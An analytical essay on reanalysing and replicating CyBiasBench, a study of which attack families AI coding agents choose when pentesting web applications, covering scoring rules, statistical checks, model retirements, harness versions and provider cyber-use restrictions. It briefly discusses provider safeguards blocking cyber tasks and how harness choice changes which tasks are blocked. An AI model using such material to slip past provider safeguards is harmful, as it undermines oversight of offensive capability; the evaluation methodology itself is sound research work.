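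They also collected 37 discrepancies in which two tools or conventions gave different values for success, cost or time in comparable cases. For example, the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The programs also worded the prompts differently, which may have changed the model's answers, so the gap can't be attributed to scoring alone. The same applies to the largest discrepancy in success rates, of up to 24.6 points, which comes from different prompt templates.

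Tools count cached tokens differently, which can affect tokens per success. Providers often store the beginning of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. Some tools include these cached tokens in the input total and others list them separately, which can double the count for the same request. Lim and colleagues define total tokens as prompt plus completion tokens but don't mention cached ones. If the five providers count cached tokens differently, the ranking of agents with similar efficiency could change, but this wouldn't explain the whole difference between Gemini and GLM, which is more than ninefold.

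To isolate the effect of scoring, Masters and colleagues applied different rules to saved outputs without running any models again.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Different ways of extracting and running the code | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different ways of extracting the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Missing solutions count as failures, or are excluded | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
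| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules, or a language model as judge | 4.17 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Final state of the database, or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | Better than the median entry, or good enough for a gold medal | 20.9 |

On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of the submissions beat the median and 13.3% would have won gold. This is the largest effect but the least surprising, because these are obviously different achievements. A reader who knows which measure a study reports would not confuse them.

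The τ-bench result is more worrying because both rules are plausible ways to decide whether an agent completed the same task, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the database accepts any route to the right result, while checking the tool calls can reject a valid but unusual one.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, submitted no solution for 50 and 4 of them, respectively. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded. Counting them as failures seems better here, because producing a solution is part of the task. A provider's block is different because it may prevent an agent from showing what it can do.

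Masters and colleagues used only benchmarks that already had at least two public scoring rules, so their cases may overstate how much scores usually depend on the rule. Still, changing the rule had only small effects on HumanEval and GPQA, which suggests that the rule matters more for agents, whose results are more open to interpretation than short answers.

### Making the rules checkable

Releasing the code is necessary because a written description rarely covers every case. But readers can miss an important choice made in a single line of code, such as one that skips empty sessions. A release should therefore also list the rules in plain language, with a reason for each and a link to the code that applies it, and a rollout card has a place for this list.

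Small test files can show whether the code follows the stated rules. A file with the two sessions above (2 successes in 4 attempts and 10 in 100) should give an ASR of 30% under the CyBiasBench rule. Other files could contain an empty session, a blocked session or a "deserialization" request. These files need only invented counts and labels, so a team can publish them even if it withholds all its traffic.

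Researchers also need to record when they settled the rules. Lim and colleagues refined some of their classifier rules after a manual audit of the traffic. This probably improved the labels, but anyone who adjusts rules after seeing the scores may favour changes that support the expected result, even without meaning to. It is safer to adjust the rules on trial sessions and leave them unchanged for the main study. If an error appears later, the team can publish the scores from both versions of the code.

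The same applies when a benchmark changes its grader. A score from CVE-Bench v2.0 isn't comparable with an earlier one, even for the same agent. If the old recordings still exist, re-scoring them with the new grader is much cheaper than running the agents again, but it works only if the recordings contain the evidence the new rule requires.

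## Recomputing the comparison from the released files

A reader who knows the scoring rules can recompute the CyBiasBench comparison from the session records, request-level trace and token-use summaries. Lim and colleagues provide scripts for this, which they say take about one minute to run on an ordinary processor.

Running those scripts shows that they work on another computer and return the published numbers. But a script that applies a formula wrongly will repeat the error, so it is worth writing a second, short script from the definitions in the paper and comparing the results.

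### From the files to the tables

The work goes in this order:

1. Count the sessions in each cell.
2. Join the session records to the trace.
3. Recompute each session's figures from its requests.
4. Rebuild the published tables.
5. Rerun the statistical tests.
6. Try other defensible analyses and see which conclusions change.

The free-choice part should have three sessions for each of 60 combinations of agent, target and prompt. The steered part should have three for each of 150 combinations of agent, requested attack family and target. Counting comes first because a missing session can shift an average without causing an error message. A complete count is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because a few crashes are likely in 630 sessions, and a team that reran the crashed ones without reporting it would also end up with three per combination.

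Every row of the trace should match exactly one session record by its `record_id`, and the request numbers within a session should run from zero without gaps, since a gap would mean that somebody had removed requests. The join copies a session's figures onto each of its requests, so sessions with more requests count more in an average over the joined rows. Suppose one session has 4 requests and an entropy of 0, and another has 100 requests and an entropy of 2. The average over sessions is 1, but the average over the joined rows is 1.92. The reader should therefore go back to one row per session before averaging.

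To recompute a session, the reader drops the requests labelled "others" and counts the remaining attempts and successes. If the trace contains more successes than the session record, the reader can check CSRF attempts first, because the scripts apply their CSRF exclusion only when they add up a session. A mismatch in a session's counts usually comes from a rule about what to count. If every session matches but an agent's average doesn't, the error is more likely in the averaging, such as using a pooled rate instead of a macro-average. The paper prints most averages to three decimals, so a correct recomputation should be within 0.0005 of the printed value.

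Some results depend on random numbers and may not match exactly. For example, the classifier that predicts each session's agent was right for 117 of the 180 sessions. Lim and colleagues publish its random seed, but a different software version could still change the predictions for a few sessions.

An exact match everywhere else confirms the arithmetic, but not the labels or what new sessions would show.

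### Checks that need only the printed numbers

Some errors are detectable without downloading anything, because published statistics have to agree with one another. Lim and colleagues compare the five agents with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses ranks instead of raw values and so copes with skewed data. It ranks all $n=180$ sessions from lowest to highest on some measure, such as entropy, and asks whether the agents' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With $n_j$ sessions for agent $j$ and an average rank of $\bar R_j$, the test statistic is

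$$H=\frac{12}{n(n+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j\left(\bar R_j-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Here $k=5$ is the number of agents, each $n_j$ is 36, and $(n+1)/2$ is the average rank of all the sessions. If the agents didn't differ, $H$ would be about $k-1=4$. The paper converts $H$ into an effect size,

$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k},$$

which is roughly the share of the variation in ranks that goes with the agent.

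For one comparison, the paper prints an effect size of 0.43 and a p-value of $3.64\times10^{-16}$. Solving for $H$ gives $0.43\times175+4=79.25$. With five agents, $H$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, for which the p-value has a simple form:

$$p=e^{-H/2}\left(1+\frac{H}{2}\right)\approx2.5\times10^{-16}.$$

This is a little below the printed value, but the effect size of 0.43 is rounded. Effect sizes between 0.425 and 0.435 give p-values from about $3.8\times10^{-16}$ down to $1.6\times10^{-16}$. The printed p-value lies in that range, so it is consistent with the printed effect size.

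The check could detect the omission of ten sessions from the calculation, since an effect size of 0.43 would then have come with a p-value above $10^{-15}$, but it couldn't detect the omission of only two or three.

The same approach helps with the missing cell in the steering analysis. Because Gemini never tried CSRF in free choice, only 49 of the 50 agent–attack-family cells have a free-choice success rate, yet the paper lists 50. For a rank correlation $\rho$ over $n$ cells, the usual p-value comes from

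$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

which the test compares with a t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The correlation between an attack family's success rate in free choice and its success rate when requested is 0.702, with a printed p-value of $1.38\times10^{-8}$. Fifty cells give between $1.30$ and $1.39\times10^{-8}$, depending on rounding, while 49 cells give about $1.9\times10^{-8}$.

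The calculation therefore seems to have used all 50 cells, which would mean the script assigned a value to Gemini's missing rate. That value was probably zero, since every other agent has a CSRF success rate of zero. One cell out of 50 won't change the overall result, but leaving out undefined rates, as the paper's rule requires, should give a slightly different correlation.

### How far apart the agents are

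To compare the agents, Lim and colleagues add up the attempts in each agent's 36 free-choice sessions to get one allocation per agent. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each of the ten pairs of agents and average the results. The average is 0.0543. For scale, the divergence is about 0.053 between an agent that splits its attempts evenly between two attack families and one that splits them 76 to 24.

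The distance of 0.0543 should be compared with the distance that chance alone would produce, because even two batches of sessions from the same agent would differ somewhat. A permutation test estimates that chance distance. It starts from the hypothesis that, for a given target and prompt, the agent's name makes no difference, so swapping the names between sessions shouldn't matter.

Lim and colleagues shuffled the names within 12 blocks of 15 sessions, one block for each combination of target and prompt, so every name still appears three times in a block. A single block allows about 168 million arrangements, so they drew 5,000 random shuffles of the whole dataset instead of trying every arrangement. The shuffled distances averaged 0.015, with 1% of them above 0.028 and the largest at 0.038.

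None reached the real value of 0.0543. With $b$ shuffles at least as extreme as the real result among $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}=\frac{1}{5001}\approx0.0002 .$$

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones. Without it, the p-value would be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. This p-value is also the smallest that 5,000 shuffles can give, so it doesn't measure how strong the difference is. The distances are a better measure of strength, and chance alone would produce a little over a quarter of the observed distance.

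Shuffling within blocks keeps the comparison fair, because each shuffled "agent" has the same mix of targets and prompts as a real one. The test is good evidence that the agents differ, but as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out that they differ on only some targets.

### Agents against prompts

The paper compares a divergence of 0.0543 between agents with one of 0.0379 for prompts and concludes that the choice of agent matters more. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first is between two agents, while the second, by the paper's definition, is between a group of prompts and the agent's own overall pattern. Two points always lie farther from each other than from their midpoint, and for small differences the divergence behaves like a squared distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. If two halves of an agent's sessions each had a divergence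 of 0.0379 from their midpoint, the divergence between them would be about 0.15, which would make the prompt matter more than the agent.

There is reason to doubt that reading. Lim and colleagues calculated 0.0379 after merging the four prompt conditions into two groups, for example those with and without a list of attack families. For the four conditions taken separately, they report an average distance of 0.0258. Merging conditions should average out some of their differences, so the merged figure would normally be smaller, but here it is larger. The 0.0379 may instead be the distance between the two merged groups, in which case the comparison with 0.0543 is fair. Checking the released scripts would settle this.

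Group size also affects the comparison. Each agent's overall pattern comes from 36 sessions, but its pattern under one prompt condition comes from nine, and smaller groups differ more by chance. A reader with the trace can measure this chance distance by shuffling the prompt labels among the 12 sessions that share an agent and a target. Subtracting the chance distance from both figures would give a better comparison than the published one.

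The average also combines very different agents. Prompt wording hardly affects GLM, Claude and Kimi, whose four prompt conditions lie 0.007, 0.011 and 0.012 from their respective overall patterns. Codex (0.034) and Gemini (0.065), which use the fewest attack families, appear most sensitive to it. Some of that sensitivity is probably noise, because a session that consists mostly of one kind of attack can easily shift a total over nine sessions.

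### Separating the targets

All of these figures combine three web applications. When Lim and colleagues analysed each application separately, the picture changed:

| Target | Distance between prompts | Distance between agents | Agents divided by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice Shop | 0.0831 | 0.0378 | 0.45 |
| MLflow | 0.0717 | 0.0991 | 1.38 |
| Vuln-Shop | 0.0632 | 0.1442 | 2.28 |
| All three combined | 0.0379 | 0.0543 | 1.43 |

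On Juice Shop the order reverses. No two agents differ by more than 0.063, while changing the prompt moves Gemini by 0.195. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the application's textbook flaws, which they say draw every agent to the same attacks. That is plausible, but one target in three is a large exception, and the study can't show how common such targets are.

Chance may explain much of the Juice Shop result. Each agent has 12 sessions on a single target, a third of its total, so the distance expected from chance should be about three times as large as in the combined data, or roughly 0.045. The distance observed between agents on Juice Shop is smaller, at 0.0378, so the agents may hardly differ there. The prompt groups on one target contain only six sessions each, so part of the 0.0831 is probably noise as well. Repeating the permutation test for each target would give a proper estimate.

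Combining the targets also hides differences between agents. On the same target, agents are 0.094 apart on average, but their combined patterns are only 0.054 apart. If one agent favours SQL injection on MLflow and file upload on Vuln-Shop, and another does the opposite, their totals can look identical.

Changing the target changes an agent's pattern much more than changing either of the other two factors. The distance between an agent's patterns on two targets averages 0.217, with GLM at 0.359 and the other four agents between 0.176 and 0.190. The paper compares this average with the distance of 0.0543 between agents, which is a little unfair because that figure comes from combined targets. The distance between agents on the same target is 0.094, so the effect of the target is still more than twice as large.

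Lim and colleagues therefore define attack-selection bias narrowly, as the part of an agent's pattern of attack choices on a given target that neither the prompt nor the agent's success with each attack explains. In the abstract, they are less careful and describe the bias as a trait of the agents.

### Which sessions count as independent

The Kruskal–Wallis test treats the 180 sessions as independent observations. Whether that is right depends on what the reader wants to conclude.

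Treating the sessions as independent is mostly reasonable for a claim about these three applications and four prompts. The three repetitions in a cell are separate runs from the same starting conditions, so they are independent as long as nothing carries over between them, such as a database that nobody reset. The shared targets don't bias the comparison, since every agent faced the same ones equally often.

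The test wastes information by ignoring the blocks. If one application leads every agent to try more attack families, that variation obscures the differences between agents. Comparing agents only within a block removes this variation. A reader can do this for entropy or ASR by shuffling the agents' names within blocks, as Lim and colleagues did for the divergence.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a similar method for two models that answer the same questions. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the uncertainty from these differences. If the same questions tend to be hard for both models, that shared difficulty cancels out. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The paper gives the reduction in variance as a third, but with these inputs the variance falls by half,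 from 1/6 to 1/12 rather than to 1/9.

The 60 sessions on Juice Shop aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence for a claim about web applications in general, because they share all the peculiarities of Juice Shop. The very small published p-value, $3.64\times10^{-16}$, depends on treating all 180 sessions as independent. If the effect size of 0.43 had come from 15 observations, one for each agent on each target, $H$ would be $0.43\times10+4=8.3$ and the p-value about 0.08. This isn't the correct p-value for CyBiasBench, since averaging a group of sessions removes noise and would normally raise the effect size.

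Three targets are too few to show a significant difference between two agents when the test uses only which agent came out ahead on each. If the agents didn't differ, each would be equally likely to come out ahead on any target, and the chance that the same agent would come out ahead on all three is 25%. That chance falls below 5% only with at least six targets.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller gives a general way to handle observations that belong together. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if somebody repeated the study with a new sample. The ordinary formula assumes independent observations. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of observations in the same group. If $d_{ci}$ is the amount by which observation $i$ in group $c$ lies above or below the overall average, and $n$ is the number of observations, then

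$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj} .$$

When scores in a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive, so the extra term increases the standard error. The term is close to zero if the scores are unrelated.

Miller's largest example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error is 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered error is 1.62 and the ordinary error is 0.86. The threefold increase in Miller's data comes from asking different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, attributes it to asking the same question repeatedly.

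If every group has $m$ observations and any two in the same group have correlation $r$, clustering multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$. Each agent in CyBiasBench has 12 free-choice sessions per target. If the correlation were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the factor would be about 2.5, and 36 sessions would carry as much information as five or six independent ones.

Ignoring this seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true margin of error is twice the reported one.

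However, clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups, and three targets are too few to estimate the variation between targets well with any formula. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time, has the same weakness. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses it with whole questions as the groups, so that different wordings of one question stay together. With three targets, the bootstrap can draw only ten different samples, and three of those consist of a single target repeated three times.

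Miller advises averaging the scores of repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because pooling them would count the same question several times. In an example with a wide range of question difficulty, three repetitions reduce the variance by 44%, and even unlimited repetitions can't reduce it by more than 67%, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. More repetitions of CyBiasBench on the same three targets would have the same kind of limit.

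### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the different sources of variation together. For the entropy $y$ of a session by agent $a$ on target $t$, a simple version is

$$y=\mu+\alpha_a+\tau_t+\gamma_{at}+\varepsilon .$$

The overall average is $\mu$, the agent's general tendency is $\alpha_a$, the target's effect on all agents is $\tau_t$, the agent's particular behaviour on that target is $\gamma_{at}$, and the remaining variation between repeated sessions is $\varepsilon$. A full analysis would add a term for the prompt. A claim about an agent on these targets concerns $\alpha_a+\gamma_{at}$, while a claim about web applications in general concerns only $\alpha_a$.

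Such models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, and pulls harder when the group has little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to counts of correct answers, and the same calculation works for attack success. Suppose the typical success rate estimated from the other sessions is 30%, and this estimate is given the weight of ten attempts. A session with 2 successes in 4 attempts then has an estimated rate of $(3+2)/(10+4)$, or 36%, instead of 50%. One with 10 successes in 100 attempts moves only from 10% to 12%. This calculation is a useful alternative to both the macro-average and the pooled rate, but it assumes that attempts within a session are independent, which is false when one command sends a hundred similar requests.

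*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for these hierarchical models, and Seah and colleagues used it in the joint testing exercise. Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models stay stable with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests become unreliable. They use Bayesian estimation, in which the analyst states in advance how plausible different values are and then updates these expectations with the data.

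*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison, supports part of the argument. It tested four methods on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, and found that methods that ignored the grouping could produce false differences between language models. On the agent benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning depended four times less on the amount of data with hierarchical models than with the cluster bootstrap. The more stable estimate is not necessarily more accurate, because strong prior expectations would make any estimate more stable. The researchers who ran the comparison also distribute the hierarchical models through HiBayES, so an independent comparison would be useful.

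CyBiasBench has only three targets, which provide very little information about how much $\gamma_{at}$ varies, so the result will depend heavily on the analyst's expectations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sparse leaderboards: a model can return an estimate even when the data don't adequately support one. A reader who fits such a model should try several sets of expectations and report whether the conclusion holds.

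Hardy and colleagues also show why the intended conclusion must be decided first. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks and calculated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than the particular test conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because a different harness could change the order. CyBiasBench compares fixed pairs, the case with the higher reliabilities. But the nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' main dataset have between 33 and 307 tasks, a much broader base than CyBiasBench's three applications.

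Their formula is easy to adapt to targets. With $T$ targets and $S$ sessions per target for each agent, the reliability of a ranking of agents is

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/T+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(TS)},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the corresponding term in the model. Suppose $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and $\sigma_\gamma^2$ are both 1 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 4. Three targets with 12 sessions each give a reliability of 0.69. Unlimited sessions on the same three targets would raise it only to 0.75, whereas six targets with six sessions each reach 0.78 with no more sessions than before.

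### Testing the steering result another way

The "bias momentum" claim, that agents comply more with requests for attack families they already preferred, also deserves a second analysis, because the targets alone could produce the correlation behind it. If an application offers many openings for SQL injection and few for command injection, all agents will choose SQL injection more often and find it easier to concentrate on it when the prompt asks.

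The trace contains enough information to separate these explanations. For each attack family, the reader subtracts the five agents' average selection rate from each agent's own rate, and does the same for compliance. The differences show whether an agent uses an attack family more than the others do, and whether it also complies more than they do when asked for it. Because Gemini complies less than the others overall, the reader should also subtract each agent's average across the attack families. After these subtractions, the 50 cells contain 36 independent values.

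If the remainders are still clearly correlated, the agents' own habits are a good explanation. If the correlation disappears, the original result mostly reflects which attacks are easy to attempt on these three applications.

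## Running the agents again

Even a perfect recomputation doesn't show whether the agents would behave the same way in new sessions. To test this, a replicator needs the same models, harnesses and security tools, permission to use them for cyber tests, and a way to keep the agents away from real systems. Part of this was already impossible by December 2026, seven months after Lim and colleagues published CyBiasBench.

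### Models that have retired or changed

The Claude sessions can still be repeated, but not for long. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5-20251101 still worked in early December 2026, but requests will return an error after Anthropic retires it on 22 January 2027. These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version on Google Cloud have their own schedules, so the model may last longer there.

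Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and it gave exactly 60 for Opus 4.5. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies, but says it retires models because costs grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and hopes to reopen access to old models, but replicators can't rely on that happening.

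GPT-5.2-Codex is probably no longer available. According to *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (2026), a practitioner's migration guide, OpenAI deprecated the model on 8 May 2026, with API access ending on 23 July. The CyBiasBench paper is also dated 8 May, so outsiders would have had 76 days to repeat its Codex sessions. GitHub planned to remove the model from most of GitHub Copilot even earlier, on 1 June (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex*, 2026).

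The July date needs confirming, because 76 days is less than the three months' notice that OpenAI now promises for Codex models. *Deprecation notice*, an email from OpenAI to customers, did schedule several other models for shutdown on 23 July. By November, GPT-5.2-Codex was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which fits a completed shutdown but doesn't prove one. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but probably few academic teams could afford it.

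A replicator is most likely to misjudge the availability of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the model's earliest shutdown date. On 18 September, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but promised to keep the models available until further notice. After that, the original team could probably have rerun its Gemini sessions, but a team new to the model could not.

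The promise lasted about six weeks. Google deprecated the model and said it would automatically route the model's requests to a newer one from 1 December, according to a 2 November entry in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. The replacement is Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an entry in an independent model catalogue.

A request for gemini-2.5-pro in December 2026 should therefore still get an answer, but from a different model. A replicator who didn't notice could publish 36 free-choice sessions of Gemini 3.8 Flash under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the newer model tried more kinds of attack, the difference would look like a failure to replicate.

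Only Claude's identifier includes a date, which ties it to one snapshot. When Anthropic retires that snapshot, the request fails, so the replicator knows the model is no longer available. An undated name can keep working after the model behind it has changed, and the replicator may not notice. However, a missing date doesn't prove that the model changed, and a provider could also redirect a dated name.

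*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project that runs many agents and benchmarks through one system, also found that some providers swap a model's weights behind the same name without notice. A replicator should save the model name returned with each response, if there is one. Asking the model a fixed set of harmless test questions many times during the original study, and again before the re-run, could also reveal a change that the name doesn't show.

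Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 are more likely to remain usable in the long term because their weights are open, so anyone with a saved copy can run them after their developers stop serving them. A re-run would first require checking whether Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI still serve these exact versions. Other hosts drop old versions quickly. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the end date for GLM 5.2, which is newer than the version in CyBiasBench.

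The choice of host can also affect the results. Many hosts quantize models, storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, could by default serve differently quantized versions of a model under one name. Running a private copy avoids this but requires powerful graphics processors, which the original set-up does not need.

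| Agent | Model identifier | Status in early December 2026 | What a request returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | Deprecated, retires 22 January 2027 | The original model until then |
| Codex | gpt-5.2-codex | Probably shut down in July | An error |
| Gemini | gemini-2.5-pro | Scheduled for rerouting from 1 December | An answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Kimi | kimi-k2.5 | Unconfirmed; open weights | Depends on the host |
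| GLM | glm-5.1 | Unconfirmed; open weights | Depends on the host |

At best, a replicator can still run Claude, Kimi and GLM, which account for 378 of the 630 sessions. The missing agents, Codex and Gemini, matter most for the main claim because they had the two lowest entropies, and most of the contrast in entropy disappears without them. In the original data, the highest mean entropy among the remaining three agents is only 1.18 times the lowest, while the highest mean ASR is 1.26 times the lowest. Even a perfect replication with these three agents therefore wouldn't show that entropy separates agents better than success does. Codex and Gemini were also the most and least compliant agents under steering.

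A rerun with newer models is a new study. GPT-5.2-Codex has no agreed substitute, as GitHub suggests GPT-5.3-Codex and the migration guide lists GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3-Codex is the more similar model, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 1 April 2027.

### Old harnesses and current services

In October 2026, Dhuri ran newer versions of four of the five pinned harnesses for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow written rules.

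| Harness | Version in CyBiasBench | Version in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.50 | 2.1.307 |
| Codex CLI | 0.104.0 | 0.163.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.29.5 | 0.65.0 |
| OpenCode | 1.4.3 | 1.19.3 |

Installing the old versions is probably easier than connecting them to a model provider. Public package registries usually keep earlier releases, but an old harness sends requests in the format that was current at its release, and the provider may have changed what it accepts since then. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several harnesses after OpenAI removed one argument from requests to two of its models.

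Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 similarly rejects the sampling settings temperature, top-p and top-k for every model. Earlier versions reject non-default values only for Claude Mythos Preview and for Claude 4.7 and later, so an old copy of Claude Code that uses an earlier version should still work with Opus 4.5. But nobody can repeat the joint testing exercise's temperature experiment on a current Claude model through this API. Google deprecated the same three settings in July.

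In June 2026, Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI still works with a paid API key, which is how Dhuri used it.

One advantage of CyBiasBench is that its harnesses run on the replicator's own computer. Google also offers an Antigravity agent whose harness runs on Google's servers, so outsiders can't keep a copy of it. In September 2026, Google released a version with different tools, for example replacing a tool that rewrote whole files with one that edits a range of lines, and scheduled the old version for shutdown 18 days later.

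Harnesses can also run a different model from the one planned. Dhuri started Codex CLI without naming a model, so it ran its default, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead of the registered model. Gemini CLI was set to use Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its records also include a second model's name in 62 steps. OpenCode's records contained only an alias, so Dhuri couldn't tell which DeepSeek model had been used. The Codex mistake was discovered because its session files list the model for every request. A replicator of CyBiasBench can check for the same problems by running one trial session per agent and reading the logs before paying for the rest.

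If an old harness no longer connects, the replicator has to use a newer one and estimate how much the change matters. While Opus 4.5 is still available, the replicator could do this by running the 36 free-choice Claude sessions once each in version 2.1.50 and the current version, which would take about 12 hours in total. A clear difference would show that the harness update affects the results. A small difference would make it more reasonable to use current harnesses for the other agents, though each of those harnesses has changed in its own way.

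### Permission to run cyber tests

CyBiasBench states in its prompts that the test is authorised, but a provider can't verify this from the prompt. The model may refuse, or a separate filter run by the provider may block the conversation. Providers can change these filters without renaming the model, so running Opus 4.5 again in December may produce more refusals or blocks than the original sessions did.

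Access can also depend on the harness. In CyberPersistBench, safety policies blocked GPT-5.6-sol on some tasks in Codex CLI but not in the other harness. A replicator who changes the harness to get around a technical problem may therefore also change which tasks are blocked.

OpenAI gives approved users more access through a programme called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it has had two tiers since August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both are for "approved defenders" who want to turn security findings into tested fixes in explicitly authorised engagements. Blue provides general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends starting with it for most defensive work.

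OpenAI's programme may not help somebody who wants to repeat CyBiasBench. OpenAI would have to accept the study as defensive research, even though it measures which attacks agents choose and doesn't produce fixes. The newer models in the programme also aren't substitutes for GPT-5.2-Codex.

Daybreak could make future studies harder to repeat as well. OpenAI offers it under the model names daybreak-blue-latest and daybreak-red-latest, which don't specify a version. OpenAI recommends replacing one retiring cyber model with "the most capable cyber model available to you", so two customers who follow this advice could end up with different models. A paper that uses these services should at least report its session dates, its access tier and the model name given in the responses, if that name is more specific.

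Lim and colleagues ask users of their release to follow each provider's terms of service, so anyone rerunning the agents also has to check the terms of Anthropic, Google and the hosts of the open models. This check should come early, because an application may take time and Opus 4.5 has a fixed end date.

Outsiders face a bigger obstacle when a government institute has tested a model with its safeguards off. A developer may allow this so that the institute can learn what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Someone with an ordinary account can call only the protected version. If that version solves fewer tasks, the safeguards may have blocked it, or the institute's score may have been too high. Running more sessions can't show which explanation is right, because the same safeguards apply to all of them.

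The institute could run the same tasks again with the public safeguards on and publish both scores. Outsiders could then check the score with safeguards. If their result matched, it would give some reassurance about the tasks, harness and scoring, but they would still have to trust the institute for the score without safeguards.

### Rebuilding the environment

CyBiasBench runs its agents in containers that use a rolling version of Kali Linux, a distribution for security testing, and the build file installs whatever package versions are current at build time. A build in December 2026 would therefore contain newer tools than the original, even if the replicator followed the build file exactly.

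A replicator needs the finished image with all the tools installed. Fixing only the base image by its digest wouldn't be enough, because the build would still download the current packages and add them to the old base. The finished image's digest lets anyone with a copy confirm that it is the original, but nobody can recreate the image from the digest, so if the team deletes the image, the digest can only show that a rebuilt version is different.

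All the built agent and target images together take up about 10 gigabytes, which is small enough to archive. Lim and colleagues could deposit the shared base image, which holds the security tools, in a public archive and leave out the harnesses if their licences forbid redistribution. Replicators could then add the pinned harness themselves.

Without the original image, the best option is to install the main software versions that Lim and colleagues list, including sqlmap 1.10.2, Nmap 7.98, Nikto 2.5.0 and Python 3.13.11. Many smaller packages could still differ from the original versions.

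Such differences can affect the published measures directly. If a new version of sqlmap sends twice as many requests for the same command, the share of SQL injection rises even though the agent made the same decision. A replicator can test for this without paying for a model by running a fixed list of ordinary tool commands against the practice targets in both environments and comparing the number of requests. If the old image is lost, the new counts are still worth publishing so that later teams can compare their own counts against them.

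The targets are less of a problem. Juice Shop has an official image for version 19.1.1, and Vuln-Shop comes with its own deployment files. The MLflow server uses MLflow 2.9.2, but its dependencies may have changed unless the build file pins their versions too. Sending each target a few requests with known results would show whether it still behaves as the scoring scripts require.

### Time and money

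Lim and colleagues estimate that a session takes ten minutes and the full study takes weeks. But 630 ten-minute sessions, run one after another, would take 105 hours, or 4.4 days, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Limits on how often an account may call a model, crashed sessions and resets between sessions could all add time. So could supervision, since 105 hours is about thirteen eight-hour working days.

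If each agent had its own computer and its own copies of the targets, all five could run in parallel and finish in about 21 hours. The model fees would be the same.

The paper says only that the full study costs several thousand US dollars, so the costs below are for planning only. If the total were $5,000, each session would cost about $8.

| Design | Sessions | Time, one after another | Cost at $8 per session |
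|---|---|---|---|
| One trial session per agent | 5 | 50 minutes | $40 |
| Free choice: Claude, Kimi and GLM | 108 | 18 hours | $864 |
| Free choice: all five agents | 180 | 30 hours | $1,440 |
| Steering: all five agents | 450 | 75 hours | $3,600 |
| Full study | 630 | 105 hours | $5,040 |

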